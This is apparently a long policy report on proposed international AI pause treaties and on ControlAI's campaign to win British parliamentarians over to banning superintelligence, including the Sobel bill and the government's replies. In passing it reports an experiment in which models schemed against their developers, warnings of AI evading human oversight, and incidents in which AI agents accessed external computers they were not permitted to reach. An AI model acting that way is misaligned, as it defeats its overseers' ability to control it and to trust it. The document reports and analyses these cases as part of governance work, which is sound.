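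Scholefield and colleagues worked out the details in 2025. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would first set a training threshold, though the paper doesn't suggest a number. For models above it, public testers would examine the model's internal workings at intervals during development, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a set level. If they found the risk of misuse or loss of control unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development paused.

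It is unclear how much the pause would cover. In the TIME version, the signatories would halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping control. In the 2025 paper, the pause applies only to the model that failed, so a rival company could continue until its own model failed.

The paper is also ambiguous about the burden of proof. It first requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, then requires governments to pause development if the institutes determine that it does. An undecided institute would stop the model under the first rule and let it continue under the second.

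Institutes may often be undecided, because the tests are immature. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model able to answer biology questions can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. He would prefer trials with beginners, which might persuade a sceptical government. The TIME article suggests letting a company continue if it can show that the yearly risk of losing control is below, say, one in 50,000. That figure comes from nuclear reactors, and no existing test could establish anything so precise about an AI model.

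Institutes could also disagree. An institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to recognise one another's results, but they give no rule for conflicting results. If the American institute cleared an American model and Chinese testers called it dangerous, the treaty would offer no vote or appeal. Each government enforces the treaty at home, so the American verdict would presumably stand. It is also unclear which organisation would represent China. The TIME article lists China among the countries with a safety institute, but the 2025 paper found no official national one, only five organisations that together do similar work.

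A government might also suppress its institute's finding. The TIME article favors the institutes because they are public and therefore independent of the mostly private AI companies, but they depend on governments that may want the model. Other countries could detect a large training run from chip records and inspections, but these would reveal little about what the model could do. The paper suggests that an international body might carry out inspections, but doesn't give it power to overrule an institute. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that participants in a policy dialogue generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes. Such evaluators could help with both problems if they had access to the models.

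The treaty is attractive mainly because it is easy to sign. In 2024 the Observatory judged all existing AI to be far below the danger level, so a government could have signed without giving anything up, even if it doubted the trigger would ever be reached.

But the trigger may come too late. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, MIRI argues against merely preserving the option of a later shutdown, because the situation may not become much clearer in time. The Observatory itself warns that one breakthrough could lead to human-level AI after a few months of training.

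*AI Breakout Time* (2026) proposes an earlier trigger, modelled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would set the limit so that a skilled team breaking the rules would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to fully automated AI research or the ability to carry out biological attacks. Progress accelerates as better models speed up research, so the limit has to be well below the dangerous level. The author thinks full automation of AI research is one or two years away and therefore proposes destroying the weights of some current models, including GPT-6. A trigger that early removes most of the conditional treaty's appeal, since governments would have to give up valuable systems on joining.

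Muhammad Amir objects on political grounds in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He considers a slowdown with agreed triggers the strongest version of a pause, but doubts that Washington or Beijing would trust the other to observe it. He cites a June 2026 case in which the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability in question. The case supports the conditional plan by showing that a government can stop a model quickly, but it also shows that stopping one company's model may achieve little.

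### When a halt should end

In March 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball asked pause advocates what exactly an American–Chinese agreement would have to achieve before it could end, and who would decide (quoted in Society Speaks, *A bilateral AI pause*, 2026). Scher and colleagues had suggested some possible conditions but left the details open. These included years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

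In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a workshop on technical AI governance, Finke (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to a cap on training and would raise it in steps. Raising it gradually would reduce the risk, discussed in PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures*, of a sudden jump in AI's abilities if the limits were lifted all at once after a pause. If chips kept doubling in value for money every 2.5 years, they would be sixteen times better value after a ten-year pause. PauseAI would also restrict hardware research.

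Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. They mostly set time limits or rules for leaving, and none specifies what the parties must achieve before the whole treaty ends. START I ran for fifteen years with an option to extend, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date but let the United States leave in 2002 by citing extraordinary events. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed any one country to end the agreement for everyone after about fourteen years by giving notice, as Japan did.

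Finke thinks a good condition for relaxing the limits should track the real danger even when companies try to game it. It should also leave countries enough freedom that they don't feel driven to cheat, be easy for all parties to check, and have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks these properties in that order.

No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers can use the wait to prepare to race again. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident. Countries might refuse to create a global AI project because it could become too powerful.

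Finke rates only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, as highly accurate. But preparedness is hard to turn into a test. In one experiment he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

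He therefore recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that the parties would need to approve. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before the Montreal Protocol imposed binding limits two years later. Finke would impose limits immediately and postpone only the decision on how to lift them.

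This is a sensible way to start without first agreeing on what counts as safe, but the default favours whoever wants the halt to end. A country could block an extension by refusing to agree, whereas under MIRI's draft the limits would stay until both founders agreed to relax them. Five years is also a long time to keep a cap fixed. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 243 over that period, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today.

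### The day after an announcement

Suppose each agreement is already in force with the United States as a member, and an American laboratory announces a model that automates most AI research. This scenario isn't remote, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude already leads.

| Agreement | Was the model legal? | The next day |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | No, if it used over 10^24 FLOP or counts as human-level | Washington must end its use; members report the case to the UN Security Council |
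| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Yes, if the institutes had not objected | No automatic pause; the institutes must judge the risk |
| PauseAI's proposal | Only with the agency's approval and a guarantee of safety | The agency must block release if the model has dangerous abilities |
| MIRI's draft | No, if it used over 10^24 FLOP without an exception | Washington must stop the project; the technical body's director-general can tighten limits for thirty days |
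| Finke's scheme | Yes, if training stayed under the cap | No new duty unless the laboratory broke the cap |

If a cap were in force, the announcement would probably be an admission that the laboratory had broken it, and governments would want to know why inspectors had missed the training run. The case would be harder if the laboratory had stayed under the cap by using better methods. Miotti and Wasil's separate ban on human-level AI might apply, but members would have to decide whether the model qualified, with no agency to advise them. MIRI's ban on research might also apply, but the laboratory would have broken no rule under Finke's scheme.

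Another gap in the conditional treaty is that it pauses a model's development but lets a company keep using a finished model internally to design its successor while the institutes deliberate. PauseAI's 2025 proposal requires approval for "deployment" but doesn't make clear whether that includes a company's own use, which would matter most for a model that designs its successor.

If the laboratory were in a country outside the agreement, Finke would let members withdraw on four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months to construct. A model that can do most AI research might improve without a new data centre, so members could fall behind before they were free to respond.

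## Recruiting British parliamentarians one meeting at a time

No government backs any of these treaty texts. ControlAI is looking for governments that would support one, and it began with individual members of Britain's parliaments. Its staff write to politicians they have never met and ask for a meeting. There they explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction, then ask the politician to sign a short campaign statement, which ControlAI publishes with its supporters' names. By 5 May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed.

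The meetings with parliamentarians put the Direct Institutional Plan into practice. Campaigners write policies to prevent superintelligence, then take them to everyone involved in democratic politics, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and ask each to take a position. ControlAI's proposed policies include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research, and licences for advanced AI development.

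ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* explains why the group rejected the more usual approaches. Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities can only report what they find and hope that someone else acts. Others try to place trusted people inside AI companies and governments, which ControlAI considers undemocratic and hard to expand, because there are few such jobs, whereas there are always more politicians to brief. ControlAI presents its own plan as covering the whole problem, though that plan also depends on governments to do the last and hardest part.

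### How a briefing works

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, described the early meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). García Martínez first looked for politicians already interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Writing to strangers worked better than expected, as long as ControlAI followed up when nobody replied. At the end of each meeting, García Martínez tried to ask which colleague might also like a meeting.

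Politicians had some reason to accept a meeting. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituency work, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in these early meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. A 45-minute briefing let them ask basic questions.

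The briefers rely heavily on other people's authority. García Martínez found that a stranger who says AI could cause extinction has to prove it on the spot. It worked better to hand the politician the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and let them read the names. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The conversation then turns to why the people building the technology are worried.

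At that point the briefer explains how developers train AI, because many politicians had assumed that if a model deceives its users, an engineer told it to. The briefer might then describe an experiment in which models schemed against their developers, and point out that engineers have to show a bridge or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it. ControlAI also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll it helped run, in which 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them.

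Some politicians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. ControlAI replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that another parliamentarian interrupted to ask what a single lawmaker could do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

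The signature gives such a person something to do straight away. ControlAI also uses it to judge whether the meeting worked, because parliamentarians are usually too polite to say they found a briefing foolish. After signing, a lawmaker may speak about the danger in public and eventually act on it in Parliament. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, compare these stages to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many prospects get from each stage to the next. They say that even a new graduate can work on raising one of these numbers.

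Campaigners who work to a number can raise it by asking lawmakers for less. Miotti and colleagues partly guard against this by also counting the public declarations that lawmakers make after a briefing. A declaration counts only if it mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence, so a speech about deepfakes or lost jobs doesn't. In 2026 the count was 21 when the statement had about 120 supporters, so fewer than one signatory in five can have made such a declaration. A few have gone further and backed debates, an amendment and a bill.

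### From awareness to a treaty

ControlAI starts by raising awareness because Andrea Miotti argues that preventing superintelligence would take money, diplomatic effort and years of attention, which no government will commit unless it understands the danger. Once enough countries take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war, they can form a coalition, pass national bans and negotiate a treaty modelled on non-proliferation agreements, with inspections and sanctions to enforce it.

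Ministers and officials negotiate treaties, but Miotti and colleagues start with backbenchers because governments rarely take bold positions on their own. Ministers respond to colleagues, news coverage and voters, and a parliament can refuse them money or vote them out of office. The pressure has to come from many directions, they argue, because a government can ignore a small faction. It also has to be specifically about extinction, or the government will settle for half-measures that leave companies free to build superintelligence.

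Miotti and colleagues expect less resistance than most political campaigns meet, because almost nobody wants to risk extinction. But people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about how likely it is. A minister might also accept that superintelligence is dangerous and conclude that Britain or an ally should build it first. The theory depends on lawmakers believing both that the danger is real and that nobody can manage it, and a short meeting may persuade them only of the danger.

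The three put the chance of an international ban at about 10% if ControlAI had $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They say these figures come mostly from gut feeling. The hurdles they considered include making the issue one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries. By ControlAI's own reasoning, then, winning over the whole British Parliament would be only a small part of securing a ban.

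### Who signed, and how fast

The most detailed British figures come from a 2026 assessment by lgonza and another member of the Torchbearer Community, a network that works with ControlAI. They report that ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts in December 2024. Of the 125 people who had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about three of its nine to fifteen staff worked directly on persuading British parliamentarians.

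The signatories come from across the political spectrum. They include John McDonnell on the left of the Labour Party, the Conservative Desmond Swayne, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, and Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

The most recent counts are hardly higher. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put the number at more than 125 on 30 July, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page still gave it as "over 125" in August. The total is cumulative, so it may include people who have since left office.

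García Martínez describes three phases of growth. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody wanted to go first. The next thirty or forty came steadily, at the pace of the briefings. After that, each new signature took less work, as existing supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents wrote in. In February 2026, García Martínez thought the message was spreading faster and faster.

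Judged by signatures alone, the campaign seems to have slowed. ControlAI passed 100 in December 2025, about a year after it says the campaign began, or roughly eight a month. It added about 25 in the next five months, or five a month, and apparently very few over the summer. García Martínez was also counting debates, articles and questions to ministers, which did increase. By then ControlAI had begun asking lawmakers for more than a signature, which may have left less time for recruiting. It may also have run short of people who were easy to persuade.

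About 48.5% of lawmakers who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting, an impressive rate for a statement that mentions extinction. In May 2025 the rate was about one in three. If both figures count people in the same way, about 60% of those met since then must have signed. The rise may be partly because ControlAI's briefers improved with practice and partly because more lawmakers were introduced by friendly colleagues. The rate covers only people who agreed to meet, so it is a poor guide to how the rest of Parliament would respond.

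The meetings don't account for every signature either. If ControlAI briefed about 160 people and 48.5% of them signed, that makes about 78 signatures. The rate excludes lawmakers who signed by email or before their meeting started, and they presumably account for most of the other 47 or so. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but the assessment directly attributes only five to ten signatures to those emails.

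Some of these lawmakers might have reached the same view without ControlAI. García Martínez mentions two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, and expects both to matter more over time. But the assessment found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had publicly acknowledged extinction risk from AI before the campaign began. It seems unlikely that a hundred British politicians would have done so within a year if nobody had asked them.

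### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three parts. The first reports a warning from Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, who called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Because this part only reports what others have said, someone could sign it while thinking those people are mistaken, though few politicians would want to explain that position to a journalist.

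The second part praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and the economy, then adds, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." This is a strong claim, and the signatories make it themselves. It has no exception for a superintelligence that a friendly country builds or a company has tested carefully. But the text doesn't define superintelligence, so two people could sign with very different systems in mind.

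In the last part, signatories ask Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They don't ask for a ban, a pause or a treaty, or name any rule that the regulation should contain. The Labour government had already promised to put AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Labour MPs who signed were therefore asking the government to keep its promise, and Conservatives could sign to point out that it hadn't done so.

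ControlAI wanted far more than this from the start. In the comments on the May 2025 post, García Martínez, writing as leticiagarcia (2025), said the group was promoting a new regulator that would license the training of any model above 10^25 FLOP and could prohibit superintelligence and self-improving AI. ControlAI opened with the milder text to build awareness, and its briefers increasingly argued for a prohibition as lawmakers learned more.

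ControlAI publishes its aims, but a supporter of its statement may not share them. When the campaign passed 100 supporters, City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported this as a call for tighter regulation. Camrose told the press that powerful models needed binding global rules, testing and off switches. A developer could comply with such rules and still build superintelligence if its models passed the tests.

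Luciana Berger, the peer who Ahmed says is leading the campaign, told him that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a security threat, putting guardrails in place, and investing seriously in Britain's own AI. That investment could conflict with a halt. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would normally forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, and Britain could not build competitive general-purpose models under that limit.

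Still, it took some nerve to sign the statement. The staffers and MPs who first saw it told ControlAI that nobody would put their name to anything containing the word "extinction". Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers went further in September and urged the prime minister to back a bill banning superintelligence, and that the government declined. If all of them had also signed the earlier statement, they would make up about three-quarters of its Westminster supporters. The true share is probably lower, but the request shows that far more than a handful of enthusiasts in Parliament support a ban.

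A signature is therefore decent evidence that a lawmaker has heard the argument and is willing to take it seriously in public, but weak evidence that they would vote for a ban, especially against their party's wishes.

### Eight other campaigns

The Torchbearer assessment compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns on recruitment speed, staff numbers and starting advantages, to judge whether 125 signatures in sixteen months is a lot. It concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, and that giving it more money would be among the best available ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

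They are open about their interest in the answer. Some of ControlAI's staff founded the Torchbearer Community and belong to it. ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft, and the figures for its campaign come from its impact report, website and staff. The work was published for criticism partly for these reasons.

| Campaign | Support gained | Time | Staff working on parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|---|
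| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | about 3 |
| The Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 80, down from over 130 | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
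| Results UK (international development) | over 375 in parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | unknown |

The comparison covers eight campaigns chosen for variety, all of them well known and fairly successful. This makes it harder on ControlAI than a random sample would. The numbers are also difficult to compare, because two of the campaigns recruited councillors or voters rather than parliamentarians, and supporting the others meant anything from joining a parliamentary group to endorsing a particular bill.

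ControlAI's lead shrinks when only MPs are counted. About 47 MPs signed its statement in sixteen months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour has gained 192 in five and a half years, also 35 a year, with fewer staff working on Parliament. The People's Pledge gained 87 in one year. ControlAI ranks higher overall because its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures.

The rate of 94 signatures a year also depends on the starting date. It is based on sixteen months, but García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests for support to September 2024. Counting from then gives twenty months and 75 signatures a year, which is slower than the People's Pledge even with every kind of lawmaker included.

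The claim that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians also seems to be mistaken. It counts 125 people out of a total of about 1,400, which is roughly the number of MPs and peers at Westminster, but 32 of the 125 sat elsewhere. The 93 Westminster signatories are about 6.6% of that total. Adding the 279 seats in the devolved legislatures to the total makes the full 125 about 7.4%. The paper compares its figure with the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge, so the correction removes most of ControlAI's advantage, or all of it at Westminster.

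According to the authors, ControlAI began without insiders, celebrities, an established organisation or existing public sentiment to draw on. The claim about public sentiment is doubtful, because ControlAI's own 2023 poll had already found 60% support in Britain for a global ban on AI smarter than humans, although few voters were pressing their MPs about it. The authors are right that most of the other campaigns worked on subjects Parliament already knew well, and a small team with no contacts at the start did well to recruit at anything like the same rate.

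The campaigns' later achievements matter more than how fast they recruited. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005 to demand a law requiring Britain to cut its emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion of support. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008.

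Signing such a motion commits an MP to very little. Zero Hour asked for more, because its supporters endorse a specific bill, and it has nearly twice as many supporters as ControlAI, but it still hasn't secured a law. The Big Ask probably succeeded because it had the support of most MPs and a large public movement, and because the government took up the idea, rather than because each signature was a deep commitment.

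ControlAI is closer to Zero Hour at present. Its 47 or so MPs are about 7% of the Commons, and a government with a majority can ignore them. The paper acknowledges that signatures are not the same as influence on policy, and that many campaigns stall between the two. Campaigns can also lose supporters at elections, as the Conservative Environment Network did in 2024, when its group of MPs fell from more than 130 to 49. ControlAI has some protection against this because its supporters belong to several parties and many are peers, who don't face elections.

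### Meetings with ministers

AI companies direct much of their effort at the ministers who would have to introduce any regulation. The assessment uses official records from October 2024 to December 2025 to count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 there, more than everyone outside the industry combined.

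According to the paper, this is not a like-for-like comparison. ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, whose meetings don't appear in the records, so the figures leave out nearly all of its work. They also leave out the industry's informal contacts and its meetings with MPs. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and a meeting about AI may have nothing to do with superintelligence or resisting regulation.

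Still, the imbalance is a problem for ControlAI, whose strategy ultimately requires ministers to act. The group has briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill, and it plans to spend more time on ministers and officials. Until that work produces results, ControlAI depends on its supporters in Parliament to make its case to a government that hears from the AI industry several times a week.

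## From signatures to a bill in the British Parliament

In January 2026, a few weeks after the hundredth lawmaker signed ControlAI's statement, the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. Both were short debates, in which one member puts a question to the government, others speak, and a minister replies. Peers don't vote, but the minister has to state the government's position in public.

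Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, he asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, given that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of future systems that might evade human oversight.

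On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the record on Parallel Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, who had co-chaired the all-party group on AI for nine years, said in the same debate that he was still optimistic about AI's potential but increasingly alarmed about its direction, particularly in defence.

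Ministers revealed little, and the government had no law planned to deal with superintelligence. One minister had already said in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 26 January, another told peers that the government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions, according to Westminster Brief. A week later, Luciana Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament).

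### The kill-switch amendment

In March, the campaign's supporters tried to amend the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP from Leeds, worked with ControlAI on New Clause 12 (NC12), which would have let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties supported the clause.

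NC12 would also have put superintelligence into British law for the first time. It defined the term as AI that can endanger national security on its own, escape human control and destabilise relations between countries. The definition was based on dangers rather than level of intelligence, an approach Sobel used again in September.

An amendment to a government bill has a great advantage because the government finds time for its own bills and normally has the votes to pass them. But the same majority can reject an amendment, and about ten supporters were too few to outvote it. The power would also have applied only within Britain, so a minister could not have cut off a copy of a dangerous model running in Texas.

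It is unclear whether MPs ever voted on NC12. The bill it was meant to amend had not become law by 7 September, when *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026), was still describing what the bill would do. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt AI deployment among the gaps in British law, so ministers had probably not gained the power that NC12 offered them.

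### What Sobel's bill would prohibit

Sobel introduced a far more ambitious measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. Some news reports leave "Security" out of the title. ControlAI had drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents it as a first step towards an international agreement.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, subvert, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The system doesn't have to be smarter than people, so a specialised hacking system might qualify. A system that outperformed every living scientist would not qualify if it posed no such threat.

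Anyone who intentionally developed, deployed or operated such a system in Britain, or recklessly risked developing one, would commit a crime. The maximum sentence for an individual would be life in prison. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed. The ban would also bind the government, so ministers couldn't start their own national project.

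The bill's definition of superintelligence is as hard to test safely as MIRI's, so the bill also covers what it calls precursors. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and, as far as they know, for what. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Automated AI research would be illegal. Unlike MIRI's draft, the bill sets no FLOP limit, and it leaves most of the technical detail to the Home Secretary.

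Read literally, the bill covers some ordinary security work. Deliberately making an AI system materially better at breaking into computers on its own counts as helping to develop superintelligence. A British firm that builds automated tools to test its clients' security might therefore risk the same maximum sentence, and a beneficial purpose is not a defence.

The ban on automated research would have the most immediate effect, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and frontier companies already use AI for much of their research. But the ban applies only if the AI shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could keep most of its automation by having staff approve each stage. Elsewhere the bill discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but it has no such rule here, so a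 hurried approval might be enough.

The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. Like NC12, these powers are mostly limited to the UK. Work done wholly abroad would not be an offence, so OpenAI could keep training models in the United States.

The bill addresses this limitation by legally requiring the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement whose main purpose is a worldwide ban, with verification and rules for monitoring precursors. The government would have to convene or co-convene at least two ministerial meetings a year and report to Parliament on its progress. The only governments it would have to work with are those of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Home Secretary would decide whether to involve China.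 Because the bill only requires the Home Secretary to seek an agreement, a minister who held every meeting without reaching one would have complied.

### Ten minutes and a Friday

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law. One opponent may reply at the same length, and MPs then decide whether to let the bill be introduced. They usually do so without a formal vote, and this stage is easy to pass. Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control", borrowing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

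The next stage is second reading, a bill's first full debate, which few Ten Minute Rule bills get. MPs debate backbenchers' bills on a small number of Fridays each year, and the sponsors who won places in an annual ballot go first. If time runs out before a bill's turn, a single MP can block it by calling "Object". Pinsent Masons and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) both note that bills without government support rarely become law, and MLex adds that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. Sobel expected the bill to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

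The government had decided against the bill by the day of the speech. Figueiredo (2026) reported on 8 September, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. When more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, three days later, they were therefore asking him to reverse a decision.

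According to Stan, the letter's signatories included 15 former ministers, former head of the civil service Robin Butler and former first minister of Northern Ireland Arlene Foster. They asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

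### Why the government refused

Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the letter, also asked the government what discussions it was having with other countries about regulating superintelligence internationally. The Foreign Office replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that existing regulators deal with most AI at the point of use. It said that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, shares information with its counterparts abroad, and that Britain chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The reply did not mention a treaty or superintelligence.

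Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for a bank's loan software or a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it does much less about a system that is dangerous before anyone sells it. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had accessed external computers they were not supposed to. Narayan told Parliament that all of these incidents began in testing or development. Narayan argued that existing best practice, including close monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. That may be true, but no law required the companies to follow those practices.

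At Labour's conference, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and gave a more surprising reason, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

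John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS whom Breese quotes, considers this an overstatement. Training is lawful on material the developer owns or has licensed. Training on other people's work without permission may lead to a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to be a crime. A rich company could pay. The argument about data centres is also temporary, because it depends on Britain being unable to build the technology. It fits badly with Narayan's statement of 7 September, in which he wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI".

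A better argument for refusing would have been that a British ban can't stop American or Chinese companies and might drive research away without any benefit. Narayan came close to this argument when he wrote that no country could address these risks alone. The bill's supporters agree with him about that, which is why they included a duty to negotiate.

### The debates in October and November

The government scheduled no time for the bill, and its second reading was listed for Friday 13 November. The best evidence of what happened that day is a debate the following week.

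On 26 October Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced that Lake, an MP from the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, would lead a debate that evening. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, later announced one for 19 November and quoted Lake as proud to lead "the first ever debate" on the subject in the Commons chamber. Since Lake called the November debate the first, the October one was probably postponed. For the same reason, MPs most likely never reached Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which was due for debate six days before Lake's, as usually happens with such bills.

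The claim to be first depends on the words "in the chamber", because MPs had already discussed the subject on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a separate room for less formal debates. One speaker there called it "profoundly disappointing" that the government would not introduce an AI bill that session, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on what he called runaway machine intelligence, and British leadership through the G20. Both articles appeared before any minister had replied to him, and a backbench debate can't bind the government in any case. After the debate, the prime minister gave the clearest statement of the government's position.

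On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI could advance faster than people can control it (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*, 2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides the transcript. Burnham quoted a letter he had received from AISI the day before. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that on the present course AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the institute saw evidence that this was speeding up development.

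Burnham then proposed four principles. People should be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly stationed inside the laboratories, should check how companies manage the dangers. Governments should aim to get the most benefit from AI while limiting harm. He offered these principles to start a conversation about "global guardrails", which Britain would continue after taking over the G20 presidency at the summit in Miami.

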